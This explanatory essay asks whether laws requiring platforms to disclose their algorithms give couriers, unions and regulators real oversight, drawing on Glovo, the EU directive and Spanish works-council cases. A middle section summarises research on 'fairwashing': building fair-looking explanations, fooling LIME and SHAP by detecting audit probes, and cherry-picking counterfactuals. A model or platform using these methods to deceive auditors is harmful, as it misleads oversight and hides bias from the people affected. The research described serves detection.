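# Do laws that force companies to disclose how their algorithms work produce real oversight? The record from platform work

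## Software that manages platform workers, and the laws that require it to be explained

Platform work is paid work that an app or website hands out one task at a time. When a customer orders a meal or a ride, software picks a person to do the job for a fee. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people who work through apps in the European Union at about 43 million. On delivery and ride-hailing apps, the software also does much of what a shift manager would do elsewhere. This is usually called algorithmic management, which means using software to assign, price, monitor, rate or end people's work.

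Since 2018, a growing number of laws have required companies to explain that software. Lawmakers hope that people who know how it works can hold the company to account. Whether anyone can do so depends a great deal on what the company must disclose and to whom, as one courier's case shows.

### A courier's day in Florence

The evidence from Florence is unusually good. In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a courier for the Spanish delivery app Glovo, died after a road accident there while making a delivery, and the system then automatically sent his account a deactivation message. The company called the message an error and said an employee had closed the account by hand so that nobody else could use it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, investigated Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, and set out its findings in *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024).

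Couriers booked their slots in advance in the app, on Mondays and Thursdays at four in the afternoon. The regulator had found in an earlier order, summarised in English in its *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, that the software scored couriers and ranked them for priority in booking. A courier with a low score therefore had to choose from the slots that others had left.

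On the evening itself, the courier had to check in between 25 minutes before the slot and 10 minutes after it began. The company's software, Jarvis, allocated the orders, and a constantly updated map showed staff where each courier was. The company told inspectors that it needed the location records to calculate couriers' earnings correctly. Customers could rate each delivery with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Couriers saw these ratings but could not link them to a particular customer or order, so they could object only in general terms.

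Much of this fed into the "excellence score". It had four components, which covered the courier's last 28 days on the app and gave recent days more weight. In Florence the number of orders delivered counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work in high-demand slots for 17% and no-shows for 5%; other cities had other weights. The high-demand slots came to six hours a week, usually Saturday and Sunday dinner. The company then rescaled every component, and the total, against all the couriers in the city. Its own example was a city where the lowest value is 4 and the highest 5, so that everything in between stretches to fill the range from 0 to 5. If the stretching is linear, a courier's raw value *x* becomes

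$$s = 5 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

A courier with 4.8 in that city gets 4.0. If the weakest couriers improve and the lowest value rises to 4.5, the same courier drops to 3.0 without doing anything differently.

The software could also block couriers' accounts by automatic email, for reasons such as an expired document or holding too much of customers' cash. Staff then checked manually whether to lift the block. Couriers suspected of fraud were suspended immediately and had six days to reply, after which the company either reinstated them or sent a termination letter. In 2022 the company blocked 53,861 accounts in Italy and deactivated 6,369. It counted only 36,545 couriers who had made a delivery since January of that year, so the number of blocks probably includes repeat blocks or accounts that never delivered anything.

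### What a company can have to disclose, and to whom

Suppose a courier can no longer get the Saturday slots. The least a law can require is that the company tell the courier that an automated system exists. In 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that Foodinho had not done even this. Its information notice to riders did not mention automated processing, although its software was ranking them at the time.

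A law can go further and require parameter disclosure, a statement of the factors the system takes into account, sometimes with their relative importance. The Florence percentages are an example. Article 9 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires platforms to give the main parameters and their relative importance. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a simulation study of ride-hailing, describes this as a duty to give parameters and logic but not formulas. A company could arguably comply by listing the four weights and leaving out the rescaling, which would explain our courier's fall from 4.0 to 3.0.

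An explanation of one decision answers the narrower question of why it affected a particular courier in a particular week. It works best when there is a clear event, such as a closed account. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that a worker who slowly becomes less visible in the rankings has no single decision to contest, and that an empty calendar might equally reflect falling demand or customers' choices.

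Separating those causes requires outcome data, meaning records of what the system did, such as offers, pay, ratings and suspensions. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) uses such records to track Uber's pay and pricing over time. A description of the system cannot replace them. In Glovo's system, for example, inspectors found "Many reassignments" and "Bad rating" among the possible reasons for blocking an account, but the company replied that it did not use either reason in Italy. Inspectors could check that claim with a count of blocks by reason, but not with a list of parameters.

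Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. Workers know their own history but almost nothing about anyone else's, which is a serious disadvantage when their score depends on other workers. Workers' representatives, meaning trade unions or works councils (bodies elected by a company's employees, with legal rights to information and consultation), can compare many workers' experiences and bargain over what they find. Regulators can inspect, give orders and impose fines, if they choose to investigate. The public includes journalists and researchers, but also competitors and people who want to game the system. Wang notes that an existing EU rule on online marketplaces lets companies withhold ranking details to prevent such gaming. Under Article 9 of the European Union's directive, workers and their representatives get the information automatically, authorities get it on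 request, and the public gets none.

### The main mandates by date

- May 2018: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to copies of their data and to information about serious decisions that software takes without meaningful human involvement.
- February 2019: New York City's taxi regulator brings in minimum pay for app drivers, using trip records that the companies must file.
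- August 2021: Spain gives works councils a right to know the rules of algorithms that affect working conditions.
- March 2022: China obliges companies to register certain algorithms with the state and to explain them to users.
- August 2022: Italy obliges employers to inform workers about automated decision-making and monitoring systems.
- July 2023: New York City starts to enforce a law under which employers must publish bias audits of their hiring software.
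- February 2024: the EU's Digital Services Act applies in full, and online platforms must give users reasons when they remove or restrict content.
- August 2025: under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training data.
- 2 December 2026: the deadline for EU member states to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. All but four missed it, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

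### From disclosure to oversight in five steps

A company can obey any of these laws to the letter and leave the courier exactly where they were, which is formal compliance. Usable oversight takes more. The disclosure has to get through five steps:

1. The information reaches the recipient.
2. The recipient understands it.
3. The recipient checks it against outcomes.
4. The recipient uses it to demand a change, from the company, a regulator or a court.
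5. A change follows.

A courier in Florence who learned the four weights could easily complete the second step but not the third, because checking a score measured relative to the fleet requires the whole fleet's scores.

Most of this sequence comes from the "action cycle" that Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, American scholars of public policy, described in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), an earlier paper they wrote with Elena Fagotto, divides the cycle into six parts: a disclosure rule, the new information, the user's perception of it, the user's action, the discloser's perception of that action, and the discloser's response. Their model case is Los Angeles County, where restaurants must display a hygiene grade in the window. Customers moved towards restaurants with high grades, kitchens got cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital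 with food-related illness.

They also distinguished a rule that has effects from one that is effective. Shoppers who use a nutrition label to choose biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat have responded to the label without lowering their risk of heart disease. Something similar could easily happen on a delivery app. If couriers learn that weekend dinner slots earn points, they will try to work those slots, and the company will have more couriers on Saturdays, but nobody will have gained any say over the score.

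The cycle assumes that the disclosed information is accurate. That is reasonable for restaurant grades, which a public inspector awards, but much less so when a company describes its own software, which is why checking the description against outcomes is a separate step. Couriers also can't change jobs as easily as diners can choose another restaurant. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers have few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions where they are. For platform workers, the cycle therefore has to depend mostly on demands, backed by a union, a regulator or a court.

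### The case that mandated disclosure fails

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think mandated disclosure is a mistake. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of their book of that name, Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay in The Regulatory Review, the two give their reasons. Mandates exist because ordinary people lack expertise, but without expertise they cannot use complex information. A single form overloads them, and even a good form competes for attention with all the others. A US financial regulator designed a simpler mortgage disclosure that did well in laboratory tests, but a borrower at a real closing receives at least 50 forms. Legislators keep passing such rules because the rules fit every ideology and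 companies prefer them to stricter regulation.

When Italian inspectors asked Foodinho how it told couriers about the excellence score, the company cited an onboarding video, its website, a newsletter, voluntary meetings and the contract.

The main reply is that disclosure should not be judged by whether individuals use it. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, argued in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that company accounts are useful even though few ordinary people read them, because accountants certify them and litigants and government enforcers act on them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had already argued that reliable intermediaries, where they exist, replace mandated disclosure and do not need it.

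That is plausible for products that an expert can buy and test, but it is hard to see how it works for information that only the company holds. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes Scorecard, a website that the community organiser and toxicologist Bill Pease launched with two computing specialists in 1998. It turned factories' pollution reports into maps and rankings that people could look up by zip code. The rankings were controversial, and the local detail was coarser than it looked. The site depended on reports that Congress required factories to file. Outside scrutiny of a delivery platform's dispatch records depends even more on required disclosure, since outsiders cannot sample those records as they can river water. The European Union's directive partly addresses this by letting workers' representatives bring in an expert, and a platform with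 more than 250 workers in the country must pay proportionate costs.

So the sceptics are probably right about the notice that a courier receives on the first day of work. Their case is much weaker when a regulator, or a union that can afford an analyst, has detailed records. But Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) warned in *Targeting Transparency* that third parties may have agendas that differ from those of the people they claim to represent.

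### What kind of evidence exists

The eight American policies chosen for *Full Disclosure* had a substantial body of quantitative evaluation (Fung, Graham and Weil, *What Makes Transparency Work?*, 2009). Platform work has very little. Few of its disclosure rules have measurements from before and after they took effect, so most of the evidence consists of documents, court findings and interviews. These sources are good evidence of what a company disclosed and whether anybody could understand it, but much weaker evidence of whether disclosure caused a change.

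Glovo's score penalised riders who refused orders, according to *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Portolano Cavallo's summary of the Garante's 2021 order. The Garante fined the company €2.6 million, and by December 2022 Glovo was telling inspectors that reassigning an order had no effect on the score. The fine may have prompted a change in the software, but Glovo's Spanish parent supplies the same platform to all its national companies and may have redesigned it for its own reasons. The claim that refusals no longer counted also came from the company itself. Records of refusals and scores from before and after the June 2021 order would show whether refusals had stopped lowering riders' scores.

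## What a reader can and cannot check from a list of parameters

Even an accurate list of parameters may not be enough for a courier to tell whether the software handled a particular order correctly.

### Two apps with the same list

A hypothetical delivery app has one order to assign and two couriers nearby. It gives each courier separate scores from 0 to 1 for proximity to the restaurant, acceptance rate (the share of offered orders the courier takes) and customer rating. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and sends the order to the courier with the higher total. Courier X is close to the restaurant but turns down many orders. Courier Y is further away and accepts nearly every order.

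| | Proximity | Acceptance rate | Rating | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier X | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.825 |
| Courier Y | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.815 | 0.7925 |

Courier Y gets the order by 0.005 under the first set of weights, while X gets it easily under the second. In both cases the company would publish the same list, with proximity as the most important factor, then acceptance rate, then rating. That list would arguably satisfy the EU's Platform Work Directive. Courier X would not know which weights the app used, so X could not tell whether losing the order was a mistake.

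The two ratings are equal, so they cancel out, and the result depends on how X's lead on proximity compares with Y's lead on acceptance rate:

$$S_X - S_Y = 0.2\,w_{\text{proximity}} - 0.35\,w_{\text{acceptance}}$$

X wins if proximity weighs more than 1.75 times as much as acceptance rate. The ratio is about 1.67 in the first set of weights and 2.4 in the second, but X can learn from the published order only that it is above 1. The order alone would be enough to show that X wins if X's lead on proximity were at least as large as Y's lead on acceptance rate, because then no weights in that order could favour Y. This often won't be the case for couriers with different strengths.

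Now suppose the couriers strike for a day. Y has accepted 57 of the last 60 offers, stays logged in during the strike and refuses all 35 offers that arrive. If the app counts those refusals, Y's acceptance rate falls to 57 out of 95, or 0.60, and Y's total under the first weights falls from 0.815 to 0.71. X, who did not strike, now gets the order. The weights have not changed and the published list is still accurate. Y lost the order because somebody at the company decided to count refusals during a strike like any others. A court in Bologna objected to something similar in Deliveroo's ranking system.

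The definition of a parameter matters as much as its name. A reader who sees only "acceptance rate" cannot tell, for example, whether the app counts an offer that expired while the courier was making a delivery, or an order that the courier accepted and then handed back. The length of the counting period matters too, since a single bad day would affect the rate much more over a short period.

### What each further level of disclosure adds

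A company can disclose much more than the names and order of its parameters. In the table below, each row down to the code assumes that the courier already has everything in the rows above it.

| The company discloses | Courier X can work out | Courier X still cannot work out | Who has the skill to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the parameters | Whether customer ratings count at all | How much they count | Any courier |
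| Order of importance | That a gain in proximity is worth more than an equal gain in acceptance rate | Whether X or Y should have got the order | Any courier |
| Weights | X's own total of 0.81 | Whether 0.81 was enough, which depends on Y | A courier with a calculator |
| Definitions | Whether a strike day counts as refusals | Whether the app applies the definition as written | A union official or employment lawyer |
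| Code | How the app would score any imaginary courier | Whether the company really runs this code | A programmer |
| Outcome data | Who got which orders, and whether strikers got fewer afterwards | Why, if the rules are still secret | A statistician |

Definitions are probably the most useful thing to disclose, because they take no mathematics to read. An experienced union official will spot the strike problem faster than a programmer would. Code is less useful. A programmer could use it to find a rule the company left out, but it doesn't include data on orders or couriers.

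Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that outcome data is among the safest things to disclose, because error rates and differences in outcomes between groups give away no trade secrets and don't help anyone cheat. They would have regulators ask for this data first. If the pattern looks bad, the company would have to explain it or disclose more.

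On a delivery app, a first request of this kind could be for the number of offers that strikers and non-strikers received in the weeks before and after a strike, without any weights. If offers dropped only for strikers, that would be a good reason to ask how the company defines a refusal. Wang adds that useful records would link changes in a worker's ranking to dates and to the work available at the time.

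Some experimental evidence supports putting data ahead of code. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into yes or no, with differing degrees of bias between two groups. They then trained a second program to audit them, varying how much of each classifier's inner workings it could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor improved estimates of the gap between the two groups more than access to the classifiers' inner workings did. However, the classifiers had only five inputs each and were trained on synthetic data, and "data" meant answers to the auditor's own queries, so the experiment is a loose parallel for examining dispatch records.

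Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Rideshare Transparency*, used a language model to analyse more than a million comments in online communities of platform workers, and also interviewed workers. They found gaps in transparency about promotions, fares, routes and the allocation of tasks. Drivers needed details of rides, statistics about drivers, the platform's policies and details of how the algorithm works, and a list of parameters covers only part of the last of these.

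Workers also need skill to use any information disclosed beyond the weights. According to *Data Laws at Work*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, scholars tend to assume that workers who had the data and knew the rules could challenge a machine's mistakes as they challenge a manager's, through litigation, consultation and collective bargaining. That is a lot to assume of courier X, who would need Y's three scores as well as the weights. Those scores are another person's personal data, and X would have to repeat the check for every lost order. The EU directive lets workers' representatives bring in an expert, who would be most useful for examining outcome data.

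### When the software learns its own rules

The invented app uses a weighted sum, which is about as simple as such software gets. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) write in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that people can readily understand simple models like this, but not complex ones. A company that trains a model on past deliveries may end up with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, or a neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of arithmetic.

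If the app's engineers stopped choosing weights and instead trained such a model on a year of deliveries to predict who will arrive soonest, acceptance rate would no longer have a single weight. The model might give it a great deal of influence at Saturday dinner, hardly any on a Tuesday afternoon, and none when the courier is within 300 metres. The company could still publish an accurate average, say 30%, but that figure may not describe any actual decision. A neural network does contain numbers that engineers call weights, sometimes millions of them, but none belongs to acceptance rate in the way that 0.3 did, so disclosing them all would not help X.

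Companies can instead use tools that explain a model from the outside, after it has made a decision. LIME and SHAP are two well-known ones. To explain one decision, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, feeds them to the model, records the answers and then fits a simple weighted sum that reproduces those answers as closely as possible. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

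$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,[f(x') - g(x')]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the complex model, the *x′* are the altered copies, *π* gives more importance to copies that resemble the original case, and *Ω* penalizes complicated explanations. The weights in *g* serve as the explanation. Courier X would get a list of factors with numbers attached, much like the one from the weighted-sum app. But the list would describe an approximation of the software near one case, and whoever produces it has some choice in how to do so.

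### Explanations that make a model look fair

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the word "fairwashing" for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values, and their paper *Fairwashing* showed how much room there is to do it. They tested a random forest that predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people imagined to be asking for an explanation, the share of men it classed as high earners differed from the share of women by 13 percentage points.

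The researchers' own program, LaundryML, then searched short lists of if-then rules for one that copied the model's decisions but looked fairer. The best list agreed with the model on about 91% of people, with a gap of just under 6 points. In a ranking of factors by importance, gender dropped from second place to last. A company could give complainants this list as a description of its software, and it would usually predict the software's decision. The program did even better on individual complaints. For each of the 2,634 rejected women they examined, it found a rule list that matched the model's decision about her and showed no gap between men and women.

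Slack and colleagues built a model to fool the explanation tools LIME and SHAP, which learn from altered copies of real cases. They noticed that LIME's copies often look quite unlike real cases, so they trained a detector to tell the two apart. Their model used only race to decide real cases and switched to a harmless factor whenever the detector recognised an altered copy. Both tools picked up the harmless factor, and the researchers reported that neither marked race as important for any test case.

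One of the data sets covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The underlying rule classed all African American defendants, and only them, as high risk. Anyone who sorted the real decisions by race would have seen this immediately.

Researchers have since tried to catch such manipulation, with mixed results. LaundryML's rule lists tended to fit new people slightly worse than the group they were built for, which looked like a weakness. But a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), found that misleading explanations still carried over to new cases and even to other models. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduced a detection method that measures how faithfully an explanation copies the model for each group of people separately. The results differed much more between groups for doctored explanations than for honest ones, even when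 the person doctoring them knew about the test.

A company that gives true explanations but chooses which ones to give is harder to catch. Courier X lost the order by 0.005 and would have won it with any one of these: an acceptance rate of 0.62, a proximity score of 0.92, or a rating of 0.93. A company that wants couriers to refuse fewer orders will mention only the acceptance rate, without lying.

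Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, used census data to study explanations of this "you would have succeeded if" type. In one run, the provider claimed to pick whichever explanation changed the fewest facts about a person, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the full code, the model and the stated selection rule, but found no violations of the rule in a check of ten cases and eight in a check of 100.

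That auditor at least had a stated rule to test, but a provider can look at the possible explanations first and then announce a respectable-sounding rule that selects the one it prefers. Hinns and colleagues also found that changing the explanation method's random starting points often changed the results as much as the cheating did. They recommend fixing a reproducible procedure in advance because detecting cheating afterwards is so unreliable.

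An auditor also has to know that the answers come from the real system. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proves that if an auditor can question a platform only through a channel the platform provides, the platform can answer with a fair-looking substitute and no number of questions will expose it. A second source outside the platform's control makes detection possible, even if that source is imperfect. In the paper's test, the auditor had 750 questions in total and could check 127 of the answers against a second source, which guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor detected manipulation 70% of the time. But if the auditor relies on the platform for the second source's error rate, the platform can hide its manipulation within the expected errors.

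Goyal and colleagues found that seeing a model's internal layers was decisive when an auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or its answer to some other question. Audits for bias and audits for honesty therefore need different information.

All of this work took place in the laboratory, on census records, criminal records or synthetic data, so it is no evidence that any delivery or ride-hailing platform has doctored an explanation. But it means that a company's own explanation of a learned model is weak evidence about that model, and that records from couriers' phones, though patchy, can be better evidence than a polished document.

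### Whether workers would game the rules

The usual objection to telling workers more is that they will game what they learn, and it has some merit. If the invented app counted orders as accepted even when the courier cancelled a minute later, a courier who knew this could keep a perfect acceptance rate while delivering very little.

Companies tend to use the word "gaming" too broadly. Cofone and Strandburg reserve it for behaviour that gets somebody a result they don't deserve and leaves society worse off. A courier who learns that refusals count and so refuses fewer orders is doing what the score was meant to encourage. They also argue that a company may invoke gaming or trade secrecy to cover self-serving choices, so regulators should not take the claim at face value. The risk of gaming also depends on who sees the weights, since a regulator, unlike a courier, has nothing to gain from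 knowing them.

Keeping an algorithm secret doesn't prevent people from gaming it. The literature review in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* cites studies of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to set off surge pricing, the higher fares that apps charge when cars are scarce. The drivers did this without any legally required disclosure of how the pricing worked. One of the studies documented unusual shortages caused by changing prices at 137 locations around the world.

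The same paper, which two engineers at the University of Sydney published in October 2026, comes closest to testing disclosure directly. They simulated one day in Manhattan, from four in the morning until midnight, with 500 drivers and 52,461 ride requests sampled from real taxi records. Each driver was a language model instructed to maximise its own net income. Drivers could accept or refuse passengers, drive to another area at their own expense, or accept paid offers from the platform to move. In one version, the drivers knew nothing about the platform's rules. In the other, they received six paragraphs explaining the rules in plain language, at the level of detail the EU directive requires, with no formulas or numbers.

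The researchers ran both versions under two policies for moving idle drivers. The reactive policy pays drivers to go where the platform has just lost customers. The anticipatory policy uses a forecast and pays for a move only if the platform expects the move to earn more than it costs.

| | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Paid offers declined, rules hidden | 78% | 81% |
| Paid offers declined, rules disclosed | 25% | 27% |
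| Platform's daily profit, rules hidden | $148,040 | $150,960 |
| Platform's daily profit, rules disclosed | $142,620 | $151,290 |
| Effect of disclosure on each driver's daily income | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |

Disclosure cost the platform 3.7% of its profit under the reactive policy and nothing under the anticipatory one. Profit fell because drivers who understood the rules accepted paid offers to relocate, not because they cheated. When the rules were hidden, drivers turned down most of these offers and then, about 930 times a day, drove unpaid to roughly where the platform had wanted a driver. They also did not exploit fares, although they correctly answered every question testing whether they understood how refusing passengers affects fares. The whole fleet refused only about 50 passengers a day with the rules hidden and almost none with the rules disclosed.

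The damage to the platform therefore depended on its own policy. The drivers gained less than 1% of their income at best. The language models' perfect comprehension scores suggest that a courier with a phone assistant could complete the second step, understanding, without an expert, but no assistant could give X the scores of Y. Unequal access to assistants could also set workers against each other. When only 100 or 250 of the 500 drivers were language models and the rest did as the platform asked, the models' gains under the reactive policy came largely from the other drivers' earnings.

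How far these results apply to people is uncertain. The researchers used language models to represent an assistant that a driver might use, and did not try to imitate human drivers. The results also depended on the model. In a smaller version of the simulation, with three zones and ten drivers, disclosure under the reactive policy lowered the platform's profit when the drivers ran on Jev, the model also used in the Manhattan simulation, but raised it when they ran on Claude Haiku 5.5.

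Other limits affect gaming in particular. The drivers remembered only the short history in each prompt, and the researchers treat their result as a lower bound on the collusion that such agents might learn. Drivers could not go offline, which rules out the one trick real drivers have used against surge pricing. Passenger demand was fixed. The simulated platform assigned rides mainly by pickup time and kept no ratings or acceptance rates, so drivers had no score to inflate. A test closer to courier X's situation would give drivers such a score, publish its weights and definitions, and let them log off together.

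## Spain: works councils' right to know the rules of the algorithm

Since August 2021, works councils in Spain, which can compare many couriers' experiences, have had a right to know the rules of the software that manages the people they represent. The right came with the Rider Law, which the government negotiated with the main employers' association, CEOE, and the two largest trade unions, Comisiones Obreras (CCOO) and Unión General de Trabajadores (UGT). The law is better known for presuming that couriers on delivery platforms are employees, but the right to information, in Article 64.4(d) of the Workers' Statute, applies in every industry.

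### What a company must tell its works council

Under Article 64.4(d), a company must give its works council the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions about working conditions or about who gets and keeps a job. The duty also covers profiling. The Spanish wording, which *Derecho de información algorítmica de los representantes de los trabajadores* (2024) reproduces, requires companies to provide the information as often as each case calls for, not on a fixed timetable.

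On the invented delivery app, acceptance rate would be a parameter, and counting refusals on a strike day would be a rule. A works council could probably demand to know about both, which is more than couriers would learn from a ranked list of factors. The article doesn't mention weights, though a formula that adds up weighted scores is arguably a rule. It also doesn't mention outcome data, audits or source code, so it gives a council no means of checking whether the description of the software it receives is true.

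Companies must give the information to workers' representatives, not to each worker. Workers can elect a works council in workplaces with at least 50 employees. In smaller ones they can elect staff delegates, who have the same right. Trade union delegates have it too, even if they don't sit on the council, as Lourdes López Cumbre, a professor of labour law at the University of Cantabria who advises the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, explains in *Algoritmos e inteligencia artificial frente a libertad sindical* (2025). If workers have no representatives, this article doesn't require the company to give the information to anyone. The company also doesn't have to file anything with a public authority, so no register shows how many works councils have received the information.

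In 2022, Spain's Labour Ministry (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social) published a guide, *Información algorítmica en el ámbito laboral*, to make the duty easier to follow. It sets out what companies must tell workers and their representatives, what workers and representatives may ask for, and companies' duties to negotiate over algorithms, audit them and assess their impact. A questionnaire at the end helps companies list the information they must disclose. A works council can use it as a checklist, since a blank answer is easier to object to than a vague paragraph. But companies fill in the form about their own software, and a works council can't tell from the form alone whether the answers are accurate.

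The union CCOO's *Guía para la intervención sindical*, a handbook for union representatives, says the complexity of AI systems and companies' secrecy make it hard to understand what the systems do and to intervene.

### Workers the right does not reach

Glovo has about 41% of the Spanish delivery market, and it kept using self-employed couriers for more than three years after the Rider Law took effect. Those couriers had no works council to receive the disclosures. In December 2024 the company announced that it would hire them, about 15,000 people by its own count. It had by then accumulated about €205 million in fines and unpaid social security contributions, according to *GDPoweR* (Rodríguez Fernández, Cruces Aguilera and colleagues, 2025), a study of Spanish platform work. The law did bring couriers at other companies within the article's scope. One estimate cited in the study is that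 the number of delivery workers with employment contracts doubled from 5,464 in May 2021 to 10,980 in August 2022.

Glovo workers told the researchers that the company gave self-employed couriers a fuller record of their kilometres and past deliveries than it gave employees. Worker representatives on the delivery platforms can at least get anonymised clock-in records, which would help a works council check working hours but can't show how the software distributes orders.

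Ride-hailing drivers in Spain face a different obstacle because they are employed by intermediaries rather than by Uber or Cabify. Moove Cars, for example, supplies drivers to Uber and says it employs 8,000 people, while Vecttor supplies drivers to Cabify. The duty in Article 64.4(d) falls on the employer, which may know little about how the platform's software rates drivers. Drivers can still lose their jobs because of those ratings. If poor customer ratings lead a platform to block a driver permanently, and the employer works with no other platform, the employer dismisses the driver as no longer able to do the job.

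None of the ride-hailing agreements that Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues examined covers algorithms or workers' data, but some contain a precise rule about refusals. Under the 2025 agreement for Andalusia, a driver who refuses three trips in a month without justification commits a minor offence. Four to six refusals are a serious offence, and seven or more a very serious one. Drivers can read this rule, so a dispute is more likely to be about which refusals the app recorded and whether the driver had a good reason for them.

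### Business freedom, trade secrets and source code

López Cumbre makes the employers' case against a broad reading of the right. An employer is free to organise its business with whatever people and equipment it chooses, and she regards the algorithm as the modern form of that power. Works councils already have a right to information on many subjects, such as working conditions. She sees the algorithm as the tool a company uses to organise all of these, so she thinks the law should not treat it as something to report on. She accepts that other fundamental rights limit the employer's freedom, and expects collective bargaining and the courts to find the balance.

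The distinction between subject and tool is hard to maintain when the tool makes the decisions under discussion. A works council can't properly discuss weekend shifts, for example, without knowing how the software assigns them. An employer that explains its rules is also still free to choose them. The objection is stronger against disclosing source code, which a competitor could copy, but Article 64.4(d) doesn't mention source code.

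Francisco Gualda, who heads the legal studies office of the trade union CCOO, argues in *Transparencia algorítmica y control democrático del poder tecnológico en la empresa* (2026) that the information companies give works councils must be intelligible, verifiable and good enough to support a challenge. He relies partly on a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the explanations that companies owe people under data protection law. If a company's documents don't let representatives reconstruct how the system decides, he writes, the company should give them the code or something equivalent, under a duty of confidentiality. He also argues that an independent authority or court, not the company, should assess trade secret claims, and that until it does, the company should provide at least a working explanation.

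His other authority is a case about BOSCO, the program that Spain's government uses to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity. The Civio foundation asked for its source code, and the responsible ministry refused, citing intellectual property and security. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio. In *El principio de transparencia algorítmica en el Derecho público español*, Bonnet Parejo (2025) explains that the court treated the code as public information and held that intellectual property could justify a refusal only if disclosure would cause real and specific harm.

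Gualda's extension of the BOSCO ruling to private companies is open to doubt. The ruling rests on citizens' right to see the records of public bodies, and a delivery company's dispatch software is not a public record. He presents the extension as an analogy, and his employer has an obvious interest in it.

### When a company says nothing

Courts and inspectors have so far dealt with a simpler problem, companies that gave their workers' representatives no information at all.

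The union CGT complained that Foundever, which runs customer service operations such as call centres, had not told it about algorithms used to plan work, including leave for staff on rotating shifts. On 4 July 2025 Spain's National High Court found that the company had violated the union's fundamental right to freedom of association, and awarded CGT the €6,500 it had asked for. The court took into account the size of the workforce and that the company had, to some degree, been untruthful to avoid giving the information. Bonnet Parejo adds that the court ordered Foundever to hand over sufficient information about the system's parameters. Her account names CCOO as the claimant, but López Cumbre quotes a passage of the judgment that names CGT. Neither reports what the union then received.

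Relying on a fundamental right helped the union because it shifts the burden of proof. López Cumbre explains that once the union produces some evidence of a violation, the company must justify its conduct. Because a union can't prove that it never received information, the company must show that it delivered it. However, a mere suspicion is not enough to start this process. Companies usually reply that their software does what managers have always done, only in a more sophisticated way. Works councils that don't know the software exists most need the information, but they will struggle to produce the initial evidence.

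The Catalan government fined Amazon €2,451 for failing to inform union representatives about the digital systems that measure productivity and distribute tasks at its warehouse in El Prat de Llobregat, near Barcelona, according to Ara's *Amazon fined for hiding algorithms that control employees* (2025). Amazon appealed, lost and paid. The warehouse has more than 2,000 employees, so the fine comes to less than €1.25 per employee. Dani Cruz, CCOO's head of digital transition in Catalonia, called it financially symbolic but important for establishing the right to this information.

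A bigger fine was hardly possible, because Spanish law treats a failure to inform workers' representatives as a serious infringement, with fines of €751 to €7,500. The National High Court used the same scale as a guide to CGT's compensation. Glovo's bill for classifying its couriers as self-employed was more than 27,000 times the top of that scale. A company that considered only cost would worry about the Rider Law's rules on employment status but not its disclosure requirement.

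The warehouse workers also wanted information that Article 64.4(d) does not clearly cover. Raúl Hernández, a CGT member of the works council, said that supervisors tell workers they are falling short of the daily average, and asked, "But how can I know the average?" The average is outcome data, not a parameter or a rule.

In November 2025 the labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, told parliament that the Labour Inspectorate was running a campaign on the use of algorithms by large technology companies, and named Uber, Cabify and Amazon (Ara, *Surveillance bracelets and other controls*, 2025). In February 2025 she had proposed auditing algorithms and giving unions a role in designing and evaluating them, according to a Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social press release. Inspectors can demand documents from a company, so they could use such a campaign to do some of the checking that works councils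 can't.

### Thirty-two requests for data

Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues sought the same information through workers' own data requests. They ran the Spanish part of GDPoweR, an EU-funded project that also covered Austria, Belgium, France and Poland. Between January 2024 and May 2025, they helped platform workers use their right under the GDPR to request their personal data and information about automated decisions. Workers donated what they received to the researchers, who charted it, discussed it with them in workshops and compared it with the collective agreements that covered them. The researchers also interviewed unions and employers.

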